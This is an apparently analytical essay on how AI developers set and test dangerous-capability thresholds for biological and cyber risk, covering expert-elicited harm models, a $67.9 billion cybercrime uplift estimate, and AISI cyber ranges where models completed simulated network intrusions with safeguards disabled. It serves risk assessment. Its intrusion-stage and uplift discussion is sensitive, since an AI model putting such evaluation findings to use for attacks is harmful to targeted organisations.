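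The blog post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but objects that this finding depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that human participants in one design task had two to ten times the resources that the model had, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic reported asking outside bodies to check its conclusions on some other risks, but not on this one.

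### Thresholds that models may already meet on a literal reading

The companies' policies describe the help that would worry them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum conceded in 2025 that these terms leave each developer to judge how much help is too much, and that nobody knows which combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also had difficulty applying its thresholds. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, it wrote of the lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". The upper threshold then covered significant help with weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19, given to teams such as moderately resourced groups with expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help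 to people working towards novel weapons. But it said this reading did not match the risks its policy was about, and Anterola and colleagues report that it expected to revise the wording.

Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

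The new wording is arguably better because it includes a causal claim. Anthropic says that rare expert talent is what limits the development of novel weapons, so a model that supplied that talent would remove the main obstacle. This is at least part of a harm model, and it can be disputed. But Anthropic narrowed the threshold after noticing that models already met the old wording. It has since said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the old threshold described. Because the company did not start with a stated amount of risk, outsiders cannot check whether the new wording allows more of it and have to trust the company that the meaning has not changed.

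### Why there is no biological trigger

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a numerical limit on expected harm, the quantity in DeepMind's biological threshold, but could not derive one for biological weapons. They followed a six-step method from SaferAI: describe the attacks, model how they would unfold, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that track it, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results.

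One obstacle was the lack of a suitable test. A trigger needs a test that the best models have not already maxed out, that people outside one company have validated, and that covers the whole path from an idea to an attack. None of the tests they examined meets all three conditions:

| Test | Room for higher scores? | Validated across companies? | Part of the path covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
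| OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats | No | Partly; OpenAI built it with outside experts | Planning |
| OpenAI's newer troubleshooting test | Yes | No | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Does not apply | No | The whole path, on paper |

(Anthropic and Anterola's group disagree about the virology test only because they mean different things by saturation. Models long ago passed the experts, so the test can no longer show that a model is safe, but at around 50% it can still show which of two models knows more.)

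The other obstacle is the lack of historical data. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero, and the few cases on record differ too much in attackers, agents and methods to give a useful average. Nobody has observed how often an attempt succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. So all three parts of the estimate (attempts, chance of success and harm) are structured guesses, and researchers cannot check the total against real attacks.

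Reactor engineers could simulate large pipe breaks in experiments, as they did at LOFT, even though no such break had ever happened. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment for a biological attack, and trials like Active Site's cover only harmless parts of one.

The remaining source of evidence is expert opinion. Organizations including RAND have long asked specialists to estimate a hypothetical attacker's chance of success. But Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that covered every stage separately, compared the answers with a baseline and had support from several companies. A group led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on one.

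Experts can be badly wrong about these questions. Before Active Site's results were in, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the trial detected no benefit from AI on that measure.

Anterola and colleagues describe the trigger they would like. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage, giving a range for each estimate, and a computer would combine the estimates in thousands of simulations. The trigger would go off if at least a tenth of the simulations showed the overall chance of success rising by more than a set factor, and if the improvement came at the hardest stages. Their example of a factor is 2, borrowed from Anthropic's trial with experts, where it was a signal of growing ability. The design would therefore still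 need a reason for choosing 2 over 1.5 or 4.

They also focus on mass-casualty attacks, because the companies' thresholds do. A trigger designed for pandemics could miss much smaller attacks that still exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### The weakest-link argument

Many people find some reassurance in how hard the practical work is. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, and language models help mainly with knowledge. If obtaining materials or working in a laboratory remains very difficult, better planning may hardly matter. As a formula, the chance of completing the path is

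P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage after succeeding at all the earlier ones. P can never be larger than the smallest *p*. Active Site's result fits this picture, since novices with AI often got further but seldom finished.

Under the formula, AI help with an easy stage raises the overall risk by the same proportion however hard the other stages are. In an invented example, an attacker has a 25% chance of producing a workable plan and a one in 1,000 chance of getting through everything else, so the overall chance of success is one in 4,000. If AI makes a workable plan certain, the overall chance rises to one in 1,000. That is still small, but it is four times as high, and so is the expected harm. Anyone worried about rare disasters with enormous death tolls has good reason to care about that increase.

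Anterola and colleagues distrust the argument for other reasons. One is that some stages have more than one route through them, and an attacker needs only one to work. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A model that includes only one route would put the chance at 10%, a little over a third of the correct figure.

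The practical barriers are also weakening. Software can now help with design work that used to need a specialist, and laboratory automation is replacing some manual skills with machine instructions. Anterola and colleagues stress that none of the systems they reviewed has shown a complete path to a weapon. But they regard the protection from practical difficulty as temporary, so someone has to keep checking whether it still holds.

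Even experts may not know which step toward a biological weapon is hardest. Active Site's investigators expected novices to struggle with growing cells, since people usually learn the technique from a mentor. But more than half of the novices without AI managed it, while other tasks proved much harder than the investigators had expected. None of the tests that Anterola and colleagues examined specifically measures help with delivering a weapon, so developers could miss the point at which AI starts to make delivery easier.

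## Cyberattacks: estimating expected harm from test results

Criminals attack computers every day and surveys record the victims' losses, whereas biological attacks are too rare to check a harm model against. Researchers have therefore come closer to turning an AI model's test score into an amount of harm for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Few have tried, though, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research that put explicit figures on the risks of advanced AI. One of its two examples came from SaferAI, whose method Anterola's group tried to apply to biological weapons.

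### How experts turn a test score into a probability

SaferAI's researchers developed the method on cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories allow 560 combinations, so the researchers keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in past records and likely to change with AI.
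2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage if the attack succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and a specialist's review. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a test for each quantity, made up of realistic tasks that the best AI models can't yet all do.
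5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could do a given task on the test.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly damage, with and without AI.

Nobody has data on how much more often attackers succeed with an AI model that scores 60% on a test than with one that scores 40%, so experts have to estimate this. The researchers rank the test's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts a question such as, "If this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop the malware it needs?" A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The researchers then fill in the values between the experts' estimates.

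In an invented example, a group succeeds 30% of the time without AI. Experts estimate that it would succeed 40% of the time with an AI model that can solve a task of medium difficulty, and 60% of the time with one that can solve a hard task. For a model halfway between the two, the estimate would be 50%.

Murray and his co-authors collect the answers with a form of the Delphi method. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. Answering alone first makes it harder for one confident person to set everybody's estimate, and the discussion lets experts share facts that only some of them knew. The method can't correct a mistake that most experts share, as when forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory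 trial.

The researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation because multiplying the best guesses together can give a total far from the average. If an attack does $1 million of damage nine times in ten and $100 million the tenth time, the most likely damage is $1 million but the average is $10.9 million. In each run, a computer draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that one expert gave and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times for all the experts. The spread of totals supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". The simulation shows what the experts' answers imply, including how uncertain they are, but adds no knowledge about attackers.

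### Nine scenarios and nine experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It used two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is the set of 40 hacking challenges that also appeared in xAI's draft policy, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

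The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom, because it required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

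In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, with the largest increase in phishing. An AI model that could solve every task on both tests would raise it considerably further. Depending on the scenario, AI attracted more attackers or made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. Part of the fall therefore came from the method rather than from AI.

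Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransom scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of damage and the numbers of attackers and attempts were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the same gap exists in the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated, those results are much too low.

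The human experts also had trouble making these estimates. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however difficult the task was. Experts should have been less sure of estimates that were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and stated uncertainty varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

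The baseline has slightly better support. The researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. However, this check involved only one person and did not test anyone's judgement about AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could identify which estimate they dispute. This is an advantage over a policy that promises to act on "significant" help, because a reader who thinks the experts overrated phishing can change that figure and recalculate the total.

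### A worked estimate: $67.9 billion a year

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues made a more ambitious but rougher estimate of AI's total effect on cybercrime and compared it with a limit. For each kind of attack, they calculated expected harm as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success.

They took their baseline from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviewed 27 earlier estimates. These ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, and some came from security companies that benefit from large figures. The paper makes a new estimate by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, then adding global spending on computer security. It puts individuals' losses at about $200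 billion a year, businesses' losses and recovery costs at another $200 billion, and spending on defence at $100 billion. The total is $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It excludes harm that is harder to price, such as stolen designs and damaged reputations.

Anterola's group divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each, they chose how many attempts AI would add and what share of those would succeed. These figures were for a publicly available AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

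Phishing shows how the calculation works. The baseline has 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at an average cost of $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of these succeed:

16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The other kinds of attack follow the same pattern:

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm | Attempts added by AI | Success rate of added attempts | Added harm |
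|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Simple malware | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Fraudulent business emails | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransom attacks on small companies | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransom attacks on large companies | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| Data theft from large companies | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Four more sophisticated kinds | $90bn | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25bn |
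| Total | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

The first four rows, which cover common crime that needs little skill, supply $49.65 billion of the added harm, or 73%.

For a limit, Anterola and his co-authors used $1 billion, the amount of damage in the California and New York laws. They assumed that harm falls in proportion to attackers' effective access. If *s* is access as a share of what the public would have, the harm stays within the limit when

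s × $67.9 billion ≤ $1 billion, so s ≤ 1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015

The company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level through measures such as identity checks, monitoring and refusals. The added harm scales with the baseline cost of cybercrime, so the figure would be about 7% if that cost is $100 billion a year and 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

A harm model ought to produce this kind of result, a number against which auditors could measure a company's safeguards. The paper proposes it as a target for audits but doesn't say that any existing safeguards meet it. The number's reliability depends on the figures in the table.

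### Testing the estimate

Anterola's group did not convene an expert panel or run a Monte Carlo simulation, the parts of SaferAI's method that are meant to make guesses more reliable. They describe the figures as their own illustrative assumptions. They worked backwards from a total of $500 billion, choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and losses that would produce it, so the fact that the rows add up is no evidence that any of them is right.

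The estimate of added harm depends on how the paper divides the baseline harm among types of attack. Under its assumptions, AI adds 24% to the harm from phishing but less than 1% to the harm from the most sophisticated attacks. Moving $50 billion of the baseline from phishing to sophisticated attacks would lower the added harm by about $12 billion. The paper acknowledges that the large share for common crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

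The 60% success rate against large companies comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The paper also estimates this rate another way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.084

The two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of seven, which the paper calls an open question. Using 8.4% instead of 60% lowers the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to $52.4 billion.

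The total changes so little because most of it doesn't depend on the test. An AI model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion by this calculation, nearly fifty times the limit. Because the estimated risk exceeds the limit even at a score of zero, the harm model can't say which score should trigger action. (The paper does propose a trigger based on the simulated network, but its authors say that the case for it doesn't rest on the dollar figures.)

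Another choice makes the total too low. The table applies AI's higher success rates only to the added attempts, as if already active criminals gained nothing from AI. If the success rates of existing attempts in the first six rows rose to the same levels, the added harm would increase by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

The effect of restricting access is even less certain. Anterola and his co-authors assumed that releasing an AI model's weights would double the harm compared with public access, that safety filters would cut it by about two-fifths, and that allowing only vetted customers would cut it to $0.32 billion. They say they had no measurements to support these factors. Harm under vetted access stays below $1 billion only if the true factors are no more than about three times the assumed ones. A criminal can get in with one stolen or resold account, and they acknowledge that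 skilled attackers could pose as legitimate customers.

#### Defensive use of AI

The estimate counts AI's help to attackers but not to defenders. This omission matters most for common crime, where Anterola's group think defensive AI is most mature. They calculated that if defensive AI cancelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from common crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion, respectively. Cancelling all of that harm would leave $18.25 billion, mostly from attacks on large companies.

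This answers the objection that the total depends on undefended common crime well, but it counts defensive AI only against the harm that AI adds. Better filters and faster repairs would also stop some of the crime that happens anyway. Preventing about 14% of the $500 billion baseline would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues say that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, and that nobody yet has the data to tell.

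#### A yearly total and a single incident

California's $1 billion limit applies to one incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is the total for millions of attacks in a year. Anterola's group reply that they use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference, and that exceeding it doesn't mean any attack would meet the legal definition.

Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country's systems. Under the table's assumptions, AI would add about one success of either kind every 380 years. It would add one successful attack on a widely used software supplier about every three years. Those attacks would cost $500 million on average, and some could exceed $1 billion. Estimating how many would require knowing how damage varies from one attack to another, but the calculation uses only averages.

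Very large incidents are better modeled separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organization GovAI, does this for worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. It draws on past cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the rare software exploits that worms need, worms that damage data would plausibly do billions of dollars of additional damage a year. For comparison, high estimates of the damage from WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, are about $10 billion.

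The yearly total is still worth measuring, because many small thefts can together do more harm than one spectacular attack. Lukosiute and her co-authors also point out that the EU's code of practice may cover AI that multiplies ordinary attacks. But a yearly total has to be compared with a yearly limit, and that limit needs its own justification.

#### The conclusion that survives

Anterola's group make one firm claim, that public access to such an AI model would add more than $1 billion of gross harm a year. The estimate stays above $1 billion when the baseline changes. With a baseline of $100 billion, the added harm is $13.6 billion. With the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, which the group treat as a lower bound, it is about $2.3 billion.

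The claim is safe to make mainly because the limit is so low. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that the $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of the baseline, so almost any AI model that helps criminals at all would exceed it. The limit therefore doesn't help a company decide which model to hold back.

A higher limit would be more useful, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether harm would exceed it. Some companies' policies cite damage of around $100 billion as a reason for more safeguards. The central estimate of $67.9 billion is below that figure, but it would be $135.8 billion if the baseline, the current cost of cybercrime, were $1 trillion. Whether the estimate exceeds $100 billion therefore depends on the baseline, even if the assumed effect of AI stays the same.

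### Checking the estimates against real attacks

People would at least notice some errors in a harm model for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, where consistently collected yearly figures showing no effect would be strong evidence against the model. They also warn that agreement between two groups of estimators proves little, because both may be wrong. They suggest registering predictions before uplift studies begin, and comparing other predictions with the records of companies that track or suffer many attacks.

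They already have one such prediction. When AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal who both steals and locks victims' data should launch substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to see the increase. That increase would be much easier to check than a rise in total damage. An extra $67.9 billion would raise total damage by 14%, but the 90% interval for the total spans a factor of ten. Lukosiute and her co-authors conclude that nobody could detect such changes directly in damage figures. They suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire.

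Even a sharp rise in reported attacks would be hard to interpret. In a hypothetical example, a more capable AI model comes out, and over the next few months one country's privacy regulator receives eight times as many data breach reports as before. Investigators find that many of the attackers used AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack.

Such reports would support part of the harm model, because Anterola's group expected most of the damage from AI to come from an increase in the number of ordinary attacks. If the attackers were using open models or resold accounts, one company's restrictions on its customers would do little to limit them, and perhaps no single company could reduce effective access to 1.5%.

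The size of the increase would fit the table less well, because the table has AI adding between 2% and 20% to the number of attempts, while the reports in the example rose eightfold. The paper did warn that volume might grow much faster if AI agents ran attacks by themselves, since the number of attempts would no longer depend on the number of criminals. But breach reports don't measure attempts or dollar losses. One attack on a shared supplier can lead many organizations to file reports, and publicity can make victims more willing to report. A few months of reports from one country also couldn't establish a yearly figure for the world.

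The reports also wouldn't contain the other quantities in the formula, the share of attempts that succeeded and the average loss. And they couldn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Researchers need that number to work out the added harm, but they have no equivalent of a drug trial's placebo group because they can't observe a world in which criminals lack AI.

A rise in attacks is also hard to connect with a particular test score, because new AI models appear every few weeks, criminals take time to adopt them, and defenders change their systems. Murray and his co-authors recommend recording the abilities of the best open and closed models at each date, because criminals may use either.

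Comparing different kinds of attack would help more than following the total. The nine-scenario study predicts a large effect on phishing and no effect, or a small fall, for ransom attacks on large companies. A general change in policing or reporting would probably affect both, so the prediction would gain some support if phishing grew much faster than ransom attacks after a more capable AI model became available. If both grew equally, the experts' link between test scores and harm would look doubtful. The comparison would count as validation only if researchers published the expected sizes and dates of the changes beforehand.

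## Simulated company networks: how testing conditions change the score

One of the success rates behind the $67.9 billion estimate is 60%, for attacks on large companies. It comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers let an AI model attack to see how far it gets. A range resembles real crime more closely than a list of questions does, but the result depends on how much computing the testers pay for, which tools they give the model and how many times they run it.

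The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range, to resemble a small company's network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it has about 20 computers on four subnetworks. The model starts without passwords and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Anterola and colleagues collected most of the results below. The last column is based mainly on AISI's reports and counts the runs in which the model could use up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes).

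| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions | Runs with the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 10 each time |
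| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 10 |

No model completed the attack before 2026. Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 6 of 10 for a newer version of the model, so the second figure does not correct the first. The same post reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, one more completion than in the first reports.

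### What a larger budget buys

A model with more tokens can explore more of the network and try another plan when one isn't working. According to Anterola and colleagues, AISI's researchers found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. This must be a gain in the number of steps completed, because no model had completed the whole attack when AISI published the finding. A model that averaged 10 steps would complete about 6 more with a 59% gain. Anterola and colleagues instead describe the result as a gain in the chance of completing the whole attack.

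The token budget also affects how to read the zeros in the table. AISI says that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A run that stopped at 10 million therefore had almost no chance of success, so only five of Opus 4.5's 15 failed runs are useful evidence of whether it could finish. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The average number of steps shows that the models did improve, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear to be that no model could finish before 2026.

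The claim that there is no plateau also needs qualifying, because some models' scores do level off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. It counted a curve as flat if, at its final rate, a tenfold larger budget would add less than one percentage point. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

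All ten models that AISI tested on 71 shorter hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a separate study by AISI and the security company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

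The elicitation gap may also be growing. McFadyen and her co-authors found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. If testers keep the same small budget, they may miss more of each new model's ability.

AISI sometimes tests models under limits that it knows will lower their scores. To track progress, it estimates the longest task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that cap recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the figure. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. The cap is reasonable for comparing models, but a company that used the same test to decide whether a model was dangerous would be relying on a score that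 the cap had lowered.

### A harder network, with an error in the router

The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize models for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The network has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in.

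AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research part of the network without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, behaviors AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

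GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were $429 and 42.6 hours.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other conditions that made the attack easier. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to intrusions. AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router misconfiguration also let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

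AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could also improve the results. Because every completed run succeeded, any improvement would have to mean faster runs, lower costs or success against harder targets.

More effort by the testers would narrow the elicitation gap, but because the test has no defenders, they still would not learn how often the same model would succeed against a company whose security staff were watching. Estimating that requires a harm model that links test results to real attacks.

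The router error is different because AISI can fix it and repeat the test. Until then, nobody can be sure the two models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so the error evidently didn't make the range easy for every model.

The change could not have been predicted from completion counts, because one model failed every time and the next one tested succeeded every time. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed had risen from 11 to 16 before any model finished. A safety buffer needs partial results like these, which could have let a company anticipate the first completion.

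### A trigger at the first completed attack

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a common trigger for all developers, based on The Last Ones. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of full completions was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the budget at 100 million tokens and choose the tools and the number of runs in advance. This trigger is the lowest of several levels in the proposal. The higher levels cover models that find software flaws by themselves and models that break into well-defended networks.

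The group stated the rule with a Clopper–Pearson interval to keep a single chance result from setting off the trigger. This interval is a standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit an observed count. At 95% confidence, its lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The trigger goes off when this lower bound is above zero.

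With one success in ten runs, the lower bound *p* satisfies

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent. That is above zero, and the trigger goes off. It would also go off after one success in a thousand runs, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed at all. The statistical condition therefore adds nothing to "act after the first success", and gives no protection against one lucky run. It also treats every success as genuine, even if the model got in through a mistake in the range.

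The opposite error is more worrying. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all ten runs about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). After ten failures, the upper end of the interval is 31%, so the model could still succeed in nearly a third of its attempts.

A stricter rule would ask for a lower bound above 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten. Another option is to keep the rule of one success but do more runs. The table gives the chance that each version goes off:

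| True success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 3 successes in 10 | At least 1 success in 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 52% |
| 5% | 40% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring three successes almost eliminates lucky triggers, but it misses a model with a 20% success rate two times out of three. It would also have made the response to GPT-5.5 depend on whether the count was 2 or 3.

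The last column applies the rule-out standard. If every run fails, 72 is the smallest number of runs that brings the upper end of the interval below 5%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per token on Zero Energy, a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $230, so 72 runs would cost about $17,000. That is a small sum for a company that trains such models, so it has little reason to settle for ten runs when the result determines which safeguards a model needs.

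Acting after one success is defensible for two other reasons. First, the model only triggers stronger safeguards, so a false alarm does less damage than it would if it halted development. Second, attackers can try again. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts and each attempt costs $230, a successful attack costs about $23,000 on average. A low success rate offers little protection to a company that doesn't notice the failed attempts, although a company that notices them may be able to block the attacker.

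Anterola and colleagues say their harm model is "not a premise of the trigger". They instead justify the trigger by arguing that no model released before 2026 had completed the range, that a line between no completions and some is harder to dispute than one at, say, 5%, and that OpenAI and AISI had both seen something important in the first models to cross it.

This protects the trigger from the weaknesses of the $67.9 billion estimate, but it also leaves the trigger with no link to an amount of harm. The first completion is a sign that something has changed, which is a good reason for a company to look more closely. Whether a completion occurs depends on the range as well as the model. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office network. A trigger based on Cooling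 Tower would therefore not have been met. Choosing between the two ranges would require knowing which one better predicts damage outside the laboratory.

The proposed shared trigger would still have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the range more often than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so did not require a response. AISI is the only organization known to have run The Last Ones across many generations of models, and Anterola's group notes that nobody has yet independently replicated its results.

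### Tools, hints and further training

A language model needs other software, often called a harness or scaffold, to run commands, keep track of what it has tried and decide when to start again. When Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. But Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Using the original ranking to decide which models needed safeguards would have missed models that could achieve the same result with that harness.

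Testing conditions also change scores in areas other than hacking. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3%. If a developer had set a threshold at 80% on such a test, the model would have crossed it only on the adapted setup.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used another set of simulated networks, reports that hints also raised the score: GPT-5.5 succeeded 31.71% of the time with the least help and 46.34% with more concrete hints. A criminal who knew something about the target could supply similar hints. AISI's test of Zero Energy did not cover this case because it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

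McFadyen and her co-authors found that just letting a model submit another answer raised scores on all five tests where they could measure the effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, repeated submissions added 9 percentage points without feedback and 25 when the model was told whether each answer was right. A hacker can give a model that feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but someone who asks a difficult medical question usually can't.

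Even a thorough test covers only the version of the model that was tested. Between two versions, Mythos Preview went from completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10, and from no completions of Cooling Tower to 3 of 10. The first comparison alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions were equally capable, nine successes in twenty runs would still be split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more plausible. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release.

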